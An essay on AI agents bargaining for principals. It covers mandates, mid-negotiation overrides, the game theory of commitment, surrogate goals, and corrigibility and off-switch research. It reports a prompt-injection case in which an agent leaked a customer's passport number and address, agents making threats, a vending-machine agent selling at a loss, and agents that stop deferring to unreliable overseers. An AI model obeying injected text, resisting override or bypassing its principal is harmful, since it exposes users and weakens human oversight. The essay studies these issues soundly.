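# Changing an AI Agent's Instructions During a Negotiation with Another AI Agent

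## Bargaining through an AI agent, and how its instructions can change midway

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking its own steps, such as writing messages, operating other software and reporting back. People and firms have begun to use agents to bargain. The user tells the agent what to buy or sell and on what terms, and the agent haggles with the other side, which may also be using an agent. In most such arrangements, the user can still step in during the talks if the agent makes a mistake or circumstances change. This protects the user, but it also gives the other side a reason to doubt any firm position the agent takes.

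Take a baker who has bought a new dough mixer and wants to sell the old one. She asks $3,000 and would go down to $2,400. Her agent lists the mixer, and an agent working for a pizzeria replies. The baker is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent negotiates. The pizzeria and its agent together are the *counterpart*. The baker's instructions and limits make up her agent's *mandate*, and the $2,400, the worst price the mandate lets the agent accept, is its *floor*. (The pizzeria's agent has a floor as well, in the sense of worst acceptable terms. For a buyer that is a maximum price, say $2,700.)

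A restaurant chain that closes five branches might have forty mixers and ovens to sell. To avoid briefing forty negotiating agents by hand, it would use an *orchestrator*, a program, often itself an AI, that gives each agent its instructions on the principal's behalf. Current models handle the relationship between orchestrator and agent fairly well. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a prompt and getting a response. They have trouble when they meet as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy, as two negotiating agents do.

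### Where agents already bargain

Bargaining between two AI agents still happens mostly in experiments and pilots. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a one-week market among its staff in December 2025 and described it in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents haggled in the office chat system and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed work, another offered $55, and they settled on $65.

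No human could intervene once trading had begun, and the agents did not check with their owners before closing a deal. One employee found when he collected his purchases that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In a footnote, Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices chatted with their agents for five minutes, then sent them to trade books. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic attributed the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents did not know about their owners, and much less to how the agents traded.

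Companies have used AI agents to negotiate at least one financial trade with each other. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how an agent for Microsoft and an agent for the bank BNY negotiated a US Treasury trade and agreed on a price. Microsoft's treasury department had told its agent what would count as a satisfactory transaction, and humans approved the deal before it went through. BNY calls the system a test and wants to extend it to other uses, including foreign-exchange payments and collateral terms.

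Commercial services are further along, though the other party is usually a person. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several: Pine AI, where Li works, disputes bills by phone for its users; Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices and availability; and 11x.ai runs outbound sales. The paper describes a general pattern in which the principal stays involved throughout, asking for progress reports and refining the briefing. This arrangement is the opposite of Project Deal's, and it is the one in which the problem of changing instructions arises.

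### What a mandate contains and where it sits

A price limit is only one part of a mandate. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, built around the duties that US agency law imposes on a human agent. Its mandates use two thresholds to divide the possible prices into bands. If the baker set hers at $2,800 and $2,400, her agent could accept $2,800 or more on its own authority, would have to ask her about anything in between, and could never go below $2,400. Some of the benchmark's mandates also name documents that the agent may share only with the principal's consent, and nearly half forbid it to mention a particular sensitive fact. The agent also has background facts, some of which would hurt the principal if revealed, such as a deadline or the lack of another buyer.

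Real instructions can be ambiguous. In a used-car example from Li and Shi, the seller asks $15,000, gives $12,000 as the minimum she would accept, and tells the agent to walk away below $11,500. The last two figures do not settle what the agent should do with an offer of $11,700. Li and Shi score a deal at $11,500 as a breach. A principal who notices such an ambiguity midway through the talks has good reason to send a correction.

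The mandate can sit in at least five places, and a change to any of them can alter what the agent does.

The system prompt is the text that the model receives before the conversation starts. In Project Deal, employees' interview answers went into custom system prompts, and Liu's mandates are also in the system prompt. Messages from the principal or the orchestrator arrive during the negotiation and may contradict the prompt. Memory is a store of facts that the agent consults. Editing it can change how the agent bargains even if its instructions stay the same. For example, if the baker adds the line "a café has offered $2,600", a competent agent will stop considering $2,450.

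Tool permissions limit what the surrounding software lets the agent do. A contract tool that rejects any price under $2,400 enforces that limit even if the model ignores a prompt forbidding a lower sale. BNY built a control layer of this kind for the Treasury trade, which set what the agents could do and whom they could deal with.

Finally, an agent's behavior depends on its model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that give the model its general habits. The baker cannot edit them, but she can pick another model, and this may matter more than anything she writes in the prompt. In Project Deal, the same seller's folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 represented the seller and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Across all items, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to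 bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The volunteers were few and self-selected, and Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that prompting does affect how agents perform. But in Project Swap, too, the model made more difference to negotiating outcomes than the instructions did. A principal who promised not to change the system prompt would therefore still have several other ways to change how the agent bargains.

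### The overrides

An *override* is any intervention by the principal or the orchestrator during the talks. Some overrides are *stops*, which end or suspend the agent's activity without giving it new terms. The others are *revisions*, which change the mandate while the negotiation continues. Replacing the agent counts as a revision if the talks continue, because a new model has different bargaining habits even with the same prompt.

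| Override | Example from the mixer sale | Who can make it | What the counterpart sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop for good | The baker decides to keep the mixer | Principal or orchestrator | A farewell, or silence |
| Pause | She wants a day to think | Principal or orchestrator | A delay |
| Loosen the floor | $2,400 becomes $2,200 | Principal; orchestrator if the principal has given it discretion over price | A lower price, which looks like an ordinary concession |
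| Tighten the floor | $2,400 becomes $2,600 | As for loosening | A refusal of terms that seemed within reach, or a retracted offer |
| Withdraw a promise or threat | She will no longer hold the mixer until Friday | Principal; orchestrator if the principal has given it that discretion | An announcement, or nothing until the promise falls due |
| Replace the agent | A stronger model takes over | Whoever controls the account | Perhaps a change of tone |

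The orchestrator gets its authority from the restaurant chain. If the chain has told it to clear the stock by the end of the month, it may lower its price floors as often as it likes without asking anyone. But if the chain has fixed the prices, an orchestrator that cuts them exceeds its authority. The two cases look alike to the pizzeria.

In Li and Shi's definition of the problem, the counterpart sees offers, messages and pauses, but never the channel between principal and agent. Most of the last column follows from this. When the price drops from $2,650 to $2,300, the agent may be following a concession plan it had from the start, or the baker may have told it ten minutes ago to lower the price. Stops are easier to notice than revisions because the agent falls silent, but the counterpart still cannot tell whether a human decided to end the talks or the agent walked out because its mandate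 required it.

Replacing the model may be the hardest change to detect. In Project Deal, the people the agents represented could not reliably tell a strong agent from a weak one. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Nobody in that experiment swapped models during a negotiation, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a counterpart would notice. But a counterpart has less information than an owner, who can inspect everything the agent bought and sold.

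Tightening the limit creates its own difficulty because the agent may already have signalled that it would accept the old terms. In 30% of the situations in Liu's benchmark, the principal raises the limit on the third of at most ten turns, and a deal that meets the old limit but not the new one counts as a breach.

All of these changes come from someone entitled to make them. A different problem arises when the counterpart tries to influence the agent directly. In one of Liu's test episodes, the other side's message contained a fake "compliance check" that told AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent sent both. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Plain pressure can also work. In the used-car example, the buyer offers $11,500 in cash and mentions two other cars to see that afternoon, and the agent accepts. Neither episode involved an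 override, because the agent departed from a mandate that hadn't changed. The remedy is to make the agent more resistant and give the principal a separate channel, such as the private one in Liu's benchmark, so that the agent can tell who sent each message.

Suppose the pizzeria's owner gives up on the agent, telephones the baker, and persuades her that nobody else will want a mixer that old, so she lowers the floor to $2,200. This case is borderline because the counterpart caused the change, but it counts as an authorised revision because the baker gave the instruction and the agent ought to follow it. Counterparts have good reason to try this when an agent won't concede.

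### Demands, threats and promises

An agent can bargain by making offers and moving towards a price without binding itself to anything. It would often do better if the counterpart treated some of the agent's future conduct as settled. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that an actor makes a *commitment* when it binds itself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or carry a penalty. The commitment is *credible* when others believe that the actor will follow through. A party may bind itself and still not be believed, and a bluffer may do very well without any commitment.

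A *demand* is a commitment to accept nothing below a stated floor. The baker's agent says it will not sell for less than $2,650, although her true floor is $2,400. If the pizzeria believes this, it has reason to pay $2,650, since its own limit is $2,700. Otherwise, it offers $2,450 and waits.

A *threat* is a commitment to do harm if the counterpart refuses. Walking away does not count, because it only leaves the other side where it would have been with no deal. The pizzeria's agent would be making a threat if it said that the baker must sell for $2,200 or face a run of bad reviews. Agents already make threats. In another of Liu's episodes, an agent seeking a credit from an internet provider asked for $165 and added that the customer would file a formal complaint with the state if the two sides could not agree on at least $145. This message combined a demand with a threat, but it also revealed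 the customer's real limit of $145. Liu's scripted counterparty offers exactly the limit once it learns it, so the agent got only $145. A demand gains something only when the stated figure is better than the true floor, but that difference also gives the counterpart reason to doubt the demand.

A *promise* is a commitment to perform later. The baker's agent offers to hold the mixer until Friday while the pizzeria finds a van, and to have a new drive belt fitted before delivery. The pizzeria will pay a deposit today only if it expects both to happen. Promises can also aid extortion. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. The promise gives the victim a reason to think that paying will get the files back.

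Demands, threats and promises all concern what the agent will do later, and the principal can send it a new instruction at any time before then.

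## Why instructions that can be changed make weak commitments

A delegate with fixed orders can sometimes win better terms than the person who sent him. Suppose a woman needs to sell her house quickly and would take a poor offer if it were the only one. She goes to sea for a month and leaves her lawyer with orders to refuse anything below the asking price. If the buyer knows about the orders, and knows that nobody can reach her, he can pay the asking price or go without the house. The lawyer may be a worse haggler than she is, but he does better because he has no power to accept less.

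*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) traces the idea of using a delegate to make a commitment to Thomas Schelling's work in 1960. In its original form, the idea requires the delegate's orders to be binding and visible to the other side. An AI agent's instructions usually meet neither condition, because the principal can rewrite them in a minute and the other side never reads them.

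### A floor that the principal can lower

An invented example shows what the first failure costs. A buyer and a seller can create a surplus of 100 by trading. The buyer makes one final offer, in whole units, of a share for the seller. Her side accepts or refuses, and if there is no deal both get 0. Each cares only about what he or she ends up with. (A seller known for refusing insulting offers would do better than this one.)

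If the seller answers for herself, the buyer offers 1 and she accepts. If she instead uses an agent with a floor of 70 that nobody can change, and the buyer knows this, he offers 70 and keeps 30, because any lower offer would get him nothing.

Finally, suppose the seller can revise the floor after the offer arrives and before the agent replies. The buyer offers 1. The agent's mandate requires it to refuse, but a refusal would leave the seller with 0, so she lowers the floor and takes the 1. The buyer offers so little because he expects her to do this. Once the offer is made, lowering the floor raises her payoff from 0 to 1, but she gets 69 less than she would have if the floor had been fixed.

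He doesn't need to be sure that the instructions will be revised. Let *p* be the probability he gives to a revision. Offering 70 brings him 30 for certain, and offering 1 brings him 99 with probability *p*, so the low offer is better whenever 99*p* is more than 30, or *p* is above about 0.3. This threshold falls as the floor rises, from just over 0.5 for a floor of 50 to just over 0.1 for a floor of 90.

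The doubt also hurts sellers who would never lower the floor. Suppose four sellers in ten would lower it and the buyer can't tell which. He offers 1 to all ten. Four accept and six refuse, and with each refusal the whole surplus of 100 is lost.

*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) explains why the result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A delegate gets his principal more than she could get alone only if he is willing, at some point, to act against her interest, for instance by refusing the 1. As long as the other side believes he would refuse, the talks never reach that point. But if the other side tests him with a low offer, the principal and delegate can both gain if he accepts and they divide the proceeds, so they sign a new contract under which he does. The other side foresees this and makes the low offer, and the outcome is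 the one the principals would have reached without a delegate. Publishing the original contract makes no difference, because everyone can see that it will be replaced after a low offer.

Game theorists call that outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that no one's strategy relies on a threat they would drop when the time came to carry it out. The 70 in the example depends on such a threat, which was believable only because the floor was fixed.

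### Orders that the counterpart cannot see

Now suppose that the principal cannot revise the mandate, but the counterpart can't see it either. Michael Katz studied this case in 1991. According to Koçkesen and Ok, he found that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes whether or not a player uses a delegate under a hidden contract. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.) A contract that the counterpart can't see can't influence what he offers. The principal therefore takes his behavior as given and writes a contract that makes her delegate respond to it as well as possible, which is what she would have done in person.

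Katz's result leaves a gap, because a game played in turns can have several Nash equilibria, some of which rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In an example from Koçkesen and Ok, one player offers the other either $1 or $5 out of $6, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Acceptance of either offer is a Nash equilibrium outcome, but without a delegate only acceptance of $1 is subgame perfect. The recipient may hire an agent on a "tough" contract, which pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, or a "weak" one, which pays for accepting either offer. The proposer can see that there is an agent but not which contract it has.

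If the proposer offers $5, he keeps $1 under either contract. If he offers $1, he keeps $5 when the contract is weak and gets nothing when it is tough. The low offer is therefore at least as good for him if he puts the chance of a weak contract at one in five or more. This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the recipient doesn't hire an agent, because the proposer would think a weak contract too likely. In the other, the recipient hires an agent, and the proposer offers $5 because he believes the contract is tough.

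Koçkesen and Ok argue that the second is more reasonable. Hiring an agent costs money, so nobody would hire one to do exactly what the principal would have done for free. A proposer who meets an agent should therefore conclude that it has tough orders. Delegation can then be profitable even under a hidden contract, if the agent costs less than the difference between the two offers ($4 in the example).

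This argument was not made with AI agents in mind, and it applies poorly to them. People use AI agents largely to save time, and the agents cost little, so a counterpart learns almost nothing about an agent's instructions from the fact that someone is using one. Every employee in Anthropic's office market was given an agent after a short interview, so nobody could infer from an agent's presence who had asked it to bargain hard. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that principal and agent do not renegotiate once the game has begun, and they limit their conclusion to settings where renegotiation is costly or restricted, which it is not for a principal who can edit a prompt during the talks.

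### When human delegates' orders hold anyway

Human principals and their delegates don't always manage to renegotiate. They may know different things, and each may suspect the other of exploiting the difference. A commitment can then survive even though both sides are free to change it.

Gerratana and Koçkesen use a bargaining game to show how a contract can make an agent refuse a low offer, a discovery they credit to Katz. A proposer divides 3 units by offering the recipient either 1 or 2 and keeping the rest. If the offer is refused, both sides get nothing. The recipient's agent collects whatever her side receives and pays her a fee set by contract: 2 if it accepts the offer, 0.5 if it refuses. If the offer is 1, the agent would lose 1 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses. If the offer is 2, it would break even by accepting and lose 0.5 by refusing, so it accepts. A proposer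 who understands this offers 2, because an offer of 1 would leave him with nothing.

Suppose the proposer offers 1 anyway. The agent would like new terms that let it accept the offer and pay its principal 0.8. It would then gain 0.2 instead of taking a loss, and she would get 0.8 instead of 0.5. But in this game the principal can't see the offer. After an offer of 2, a dishonest agent could claim the offer was 1, pay her 0.8 and keep 1.2 for itself. Because she distrusts the agent, she turns down any new contract that pays her less than 2. The renegotiation fails and the agent refuses the low offer, which protects her bargaining position.

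It doesn't protect every commitment. In a second game, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, like two firms choosing a technical standard. The firm that chooses first prefers A, and the other prefers B. If they match, the firm that gets its favorite gains 2 and the other gains 1, while a mismatch gives both nothing. The second firm wants its agent to choose B whatever the first firm does, so that the first firm has to choose B as well. To make the agent do this, the contract must charge it 2 for choosing B and at least 3 for choosing A.

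If the first firm picks A anyway, the agent faces a loss of 2. It can offer its principal a flat payment of 2.5, whichever standard the agent then chooses. She would otherwise get 2, so she accepts without needing to know what the first firm did. The agent then switches to A and loses only 1.5, so the commitment fails. In the first game, hidden offers protected the recipient because any new contract that helped the agent after a low offer would have looked like a swindle. Here, the principal is glad to sign the new contract whichever standard the first firm picked.

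Private information can have a similar effect. In a model by Mathias Dewatripont (1988), as Gerratana and Koçkesen summarise it, an established firm signs a contract with its union to keep a competitor out of the market. The union may propose new terms after the competitor has decided whether to enter. By then the firm has learned something about its own position that the union doesn't know, so the original contract can still deter entry.

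Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) asked whether a publicly announced contract has any force if principal and agent can rewrite it in secret. When everybody knows everything relevant, the earlier reasoning applies and the announcement has no effect, because the two will always switch to the contract that suits them better. In their model, however, the agent learns something after the secret renegotiation that affects what he stands to gain, and he may then quit. The announcement can then matter, depending on whether a tougher move by one side makes the other want to be tougher too or to back off, and on whether each side's moves help or harm the other.

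None of these economists wrote about AI agents, but their models give some idea of how an AI agent compares with a human one. In the first bargaining game, the principal distrusted her agent because it could keep the difference for itself. An AI agent ordinarily can't keep money, and the principal can read its whole exchange with the buyer in the log. She can also change its instructions without its consent, whereas a lawyer on a fixed contract can hold his client to it or demand something for changing it. An AI agent therefore comes closer than any other delegate to the frictionless case, in which commitment disappears.

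The baker with the dough mixer would therefore have a more believable floor if she could not see the pizzeria's offers. But not looking is risky when the agent may misread its mandate, and services that ask the principal for guidance throughout the talks are designed to keep her watching the offers. In the restaurant chain with forty machines to sell, head office might see only a weekly summary while the orchestrator reads every message. Head office's ignorance doesn't help if the orchestrator can lower the floor itself. If the orchestrator has no authority over prices, some of the commitment could survive, because the only people who can lower the floor won't know in time that an offer has fallen short of it.

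### A mandate that the principal can tighten

The principals discussed so far would have softened their demands if they could. A principal can also wait until the counterpart has conceded something and then ask for more.

In a variation of the invented example, the buyer no longer makes a single final offer. The seller's agent announces that it will accept 40 out of the 100. Before the deal can close, the buyer has to spend 20 on inspecting the goods and arranging transport. He does so because he expects to keep 60, or 40 after his costs. The seller then raises the floor to 75. The buyer would lose 20 by walking away, whereas paying 75 leaves him 25, or 5 after his costs, so he pays.

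A buyer who expects this does not spend the 20. He knows that once he has spent it, the seller could raise the floor as high as 99 and he would still accept, since getting 1 is better than getting nothing. The deal doesn't happen, and the two lose the 80 they could have shared. The seller's freedom to revise the floor hurts her even if she never meant to use it, because the buyer can't tell an honest announcement of 40 from one she plans to raise later.

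Conceding to an agent whose instructions can change is risky even before anyone spends money, because a concession reveals information. If the pizzeria's agent raises its offer for the mixer from $2,450 to $2,600, the baker learns that the pizzeria can pay $2,600 and may raise her agent's minimum price from $2,400 to match. A buyer's agent that expects this would raise its offer in steps of $20 and keep mentioning other sellers, and it might break off talks before the two sides reach a price that both would have accepted at the start. Promises are also less reliable when instructions can change. If the baker can tell her agent on Thursday to sell the mixer to someone else, an agreement to hold it until Friday gives the pizzeria little reason to pay a deposit on Monday, unless something other than the agent's instructions obliges her to keep the agreement.

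Loosening an agent's instructions therefore weakens its demands, and tightening them weakens the confidence that leads the other side to concede. Letting principals lower their floors but never raise them would protect the pizzeria from the harm of tightening, but would leave the baker fully exposed to the harm of loosening.

### How surrogate goals work, and how an override undoes them

The same weakness affects a proposed defence against threats. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives her agent so that people who want to threaten her will aim at something she doesn't care about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, credit the idea to Tobias Baumann and test ways of building it into language models. In their example, a businessman, Bob, has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. A rival,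 Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about his business unless he leaves the local market.

The defence works as follows:

1. Bob picks an action that would cost Alice as much as the ads but do him no harm. Burning $100 is one.
2. He tells his agent to care about preventing Alice from burning $100 exactly as much as it cares about preventing the ads.
3. Alice learns of this and believes it. She can now threaten to burn the money, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success.
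4. The agent responds as it would have responded to the ads. Sometimes it gives up the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

In a made-up example, the market is worth $600 to Bob and the ads would do $800 of damage. The agent can't be certain that Alice means her threats, and it gives in to seven out of ten. Alice carries out the other three. Without the surrogate goal, ten threats cost Bob $4,200 in lost markets and $2,400 in damage from ads, or $6,600 in total. With it, they cost him only the $4,200 in lost markets. Alice does equally well in both cases, so she might go along with the surrogate goal.

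The savings come entirely from the threats that the agent refuses. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an early statement of the idea, states that the method does not prevent the loss of resources to extortion, and that the agent should ideally keep responding to threats as it did before. A surrogate goal therefore requires less of the other side than a policy of never giving in. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that with a surrogate goal, Bob doesn't need to judge how strong his bargaining position is. If he instead offered Alice money to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how much he was likely to lose to her threats.

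Now suppose that Bob can override the agent. Alice threatens to burn $100 unless he leaves the market, and the agent is about to comply. Bob is following the exchange and sees that complying will cost him $600, while Alice burning the money will cost him nothing, so he forbids the concession. If Alice expects this, she has no reason to make the threat. She goes back to threatening him with the ads, which he does care about, and ten threats cost him $6,600 again.

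Bob wants Alice to believe that his agent cares about the fire, but Bob makes the final decision and doesn't care about the fire himself. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the scheme works only if Alice trusts that the agent cares about both harms equally. Even if the agent's concern is genuine, Bob can override its decision, so that concern may not affect the outcome.

The seller's floor in the final-offer example failed because she would have lowered it. Here the commitment fails because Bob would take a harder line. A rule that let principals make concessions but never withdraw them would preserve the surrogate goal but undermine the floor. The reverse rule would preserve the floor but undermine the surrogate goal.

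Surrogate goals also have difficulties unrelated to overrides. If the agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob can give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the ads, but a rival who hasn't understood the arrangement may threaten the ads anyway and meet an agent that is more stubborn than Bob would have wanted. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), lists private information as an obstacle. Alice may know things about her own costs that Bob doesn't, so he can't be sure that a surrogate threat is as attractive to her as the original.

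### What the principal can do outside her agent

Locking the agent's instructions would stop Bob from forbidding the concession, but he could still act outside the agent, which critics of surrogate goals consider the more serious problem. Once rivals burn money instead of running ads, a refusal does Bob very little harm, so he has an incentive to choose a more stubborn agent next time. He could also campaign for a ban on threats to burn money, which would take away Alice's harmless alternative.

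This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that many firms use agents with surrogate goals, and that some of the agents happen to be more stubborn than others. The firms with stubborn agents keep more of their markets. Other firms copy them or go out of business, and eventually most agents refuse most surrogate threats. Rivals then have reason to return to threats that would hurt the firms themselves.

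Part of the problem is that an agent can follow an instruction to treat both threats alike by refusing every threat. Alice also needs to know that the agent gives in as often as it would have if nobody had ever thought of surrogate goals. It's hard to see how Bob could prove this to her, because neither of them can observe what would have happened without the idea, and the idea may already have influenced his choice of agent.

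Defenders of the idea accept that everything outside the surrogate threat has to stay roughly as it was, but they reply that this is sometimes feasible. If the dispute is isolated and the agent handles all of it, only the agent's conduct has to stay the same. In another example they give, two parties each send a lawyer to a meeting, and both commit by contract to pay their lawyers only according to how well they do when the surrogate harm counts as a real one. A client may beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer will ignore the plea because he would lose money by listening.

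I think this is a good answer for how lawyers behave but a weaker one for how clients choose them, because a client who knows how aggressive each lawyer is can still hire the most aggressive one. A client who always uses the same lawyer has less room to do that.

An AI agent is worse placed than the lawyer on both points. It earns no fee that could give it a reason to ignore its principal, so something else would have to stop the late instruction from taking effect. The principal can also replace the agent in a few seconds. In Anthropic's market, the choice of model affected prices more than the instructions did, so quietly switching models is an effective way around a locked prompt.

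### Trusting an agent more than its user

Some hope that AI agents will cooperate better than people do because agents can be more transparent. An agent might let another agent inspect its instructions or code, whereas a person can only describe her intentions. A commenter, apparently Wei Dai, questioned this hope in the discussion under Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017).

An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that helps its users find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed of what it is doing, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. The commenter asked whether this is compatible with better cooperation between AIs. If humans keep ultimate control of the resources, they can override any binding commitment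 that an AI makes on their behalf, so one AI could never trust another AI more than it trusts that AI's user.

In the sale of the mixer, the baker's agent could show the pizzeria's agent its entire mandate, including a genuine instruction to accept nothing below $2,650. The pizzeria would then know how the agent will behave until the baker sends another message. To predict what happens after that, the pizzeria has to judge whether the baker is reading the log, how badly she wants the money, and whether she usually sticks to what she has said. Seeing the mandate does at least assure the pizzeria that the demand isn't the agent's own bluff.

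The limit is real, but it depends on the user's power over the commitment, which may be smaller than her power over the agent. If a baker has already handed the mixer to a warehouse, with orders to release it only against payment of $2,650, she can't lower the price by rewriting her agent's prompt. One reply to the commenter made a similar argument, treating binding agreements as a separate problem from delegation to an AI. Without such an arrangement, the pizzeria can rely on the agent more than on the baker only if the agent will disobey her, and then she can't correct it when it is about to sell the wrong machine.

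## The case for leaving every override open

Suppose the baker's agent really is about to sell the wrong machine. The baker owns two mixers, an old one and a new one that cost $9,000, and she put the new one's serial number in the mandate by mistake. The pizzeria's agent has noticed the bargain and will pay $2,650 today. That is an excellent price under the terms of the mandate, and her agent can't tell from the mandate that it is selling the wrong mixer.

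People who want to leave every override open argue that no bargaining gain is worth losing the power to step in at a moment like this. Their arguments come mostly from AI safety research, which deals with much larger losses than a mixer.

### What a corrigible agent does with a wrong mandate

Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the term corrigibility in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, which has the same title as Christiano's later essay. They worried that rational agents have incentives by default to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. Even without malice, an agent that cares only about selling a mixer has a reason to stay on, because it can't make the sale while it is switched off.

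Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the paper's conditions as a list of five. For an agent with a wrong mandate, they work out as follows:

1. **The agent shuts down when asked.** The baker spots the serial number and sends a stop. The agent drops the deal, although its mandate rates the deal highly.
2. **It doesn't keep people from asking.** It may not rush to sign before she reads the log, or leave the serial number out of a progress report because she might object.
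3. **It doesn't seek its own shutdown.** If the talks go badly, it may not invent a suspicion of fraud so that she calls them off.
4. **Any agents it creates are corrigible too.** Say the restaurant chain discovers that it gave its orchestrator last year's price list. When head office stops the orchestrator, the forty agents selling mixers and ovens must stop as well.
5. **Otherwise it pursues its goal as usual.** Until the baker steps in, the agent bargains as hard as the mandate tells it to. It doesn't go easy on the pizzeria because she might stop it tomorrow.

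The list mentions only shutdown, but corrigibility also covers modification. Some mistakes, such as a floor with a missing digit, are better fixed by a new instruction than by stopping the agent.

Under the fifth condition, a perfectly corrigible agent sells the baker's new mixer if she doesn't notice the serial number. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent can meet the conditions and still leave its user worse off on average, and that an agent can benefit its user while violating them. To guarantee that the user doesn't lose on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The first is that doing nothing isn't harmful on average, which is reasonable for leaving the mixer unsold. The second is that the overseer is vigilant, meaning that she stops the agent whenever stopping is the better choice given what she knows.

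It is hard for human operators to stay vigilant. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

### Ranking obedience above price

An agent that maximises a combined reward for good prices and obedience will not always be corrigible. Nayebi proves that no single reward of this kind can meet all five conditions in every environment where the agent can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, or reach disasters that the reward counts as successes.

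Nayebi's alternative uses five separate scores, ranked in this order: deference to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for bypassing the human.

A simplified version uses two scores. The agent earns *D* points for waiting for the baker's decision and loses *D* for going ahead without her. It also earns a point for every dollar it makes her and loses one for every dollar it costs her, up to a limit of *B* dollars either way. Going ahead instead of waiting can raise the money score by at most 2*B* but always lowers the other score by 2*D*, so the agent waits whenever *D* is larger than *B*. If no more than $3,000 can be at stake, setting *D* at 3,001 means that no price from the pizzeria will get the agent to bypass her. The method needs a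 limit on the stakes, because without one a large enough offer would outweigh *D*.

This inequality expresses the claim that no bargaining gain justifies shutting the human out. If locking the mandate made her demand believable, the baker would get $2,650 for the old mixer instead of $2,450, so leaving the override open would cost her $200. Selling the new mixer by mistake for $2,650 would lose her $6,350. If she would catch every such mistake in time, the override is worth more than the lock when over 3% of her mandates contain one (200 divided by 6,550). If she would catch only half of them, the threshold is about 6%.

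By this calculation, a careful seller with little to lose could prefer the lock. But she can't know her error rate when she writes the mandate, because she would correct any mistake she knew about. She also can't list everything that might go wrong. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that Anthropic's Claude, while running an office vending machine, repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, which few people would think to prohibit in a mandate.

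### When the overseer sees only part of the talks

The baker may be wrong to intervene. Her agent has read every message from the pizzeria, and she may have glanced at only two. Researchers study such situations with the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to allow the action. In the original game, the human knows what she wants, the AI doesn't, and both receive the same payoff. If she chooses rationally, the AI never does worse by waiting, because she will allow good actions and block bad ones.

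The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives when the AI stops waiting. Suppose the AI's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratic the human is. The AI waits only if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β.

In an invented case, the agent expects a deal to be worth $100 to the baker, with a standard deviation of $200. If β is $100, she would approve a deal worth $100 about 73% of the time. The limit is then $200, so the agent asks her. If she is distracted and β is $400, she would approve it only 56% of the time. The limit falls to $50, and the agent closes the deal without asking. An agent that defers only when it expects deferring to give a better result will therefore stop deferring when its principal seems unreliable, which is a reason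 to rank deference first, as Nayebi does.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues give the human and the AI different information. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files and the AI writes code to do it. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the AI knows only which version the code suits. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

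| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the user can base her decision only on which version she has. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average result is 1. The best policy is for the AI to run old-version code without asking and to ask only about new-version code, which raises the average to 1.75. Mistakes with the old code do little harm, and when the AI asks, the user now knows that it has written new-version code, which would crash a computer running 1.0.

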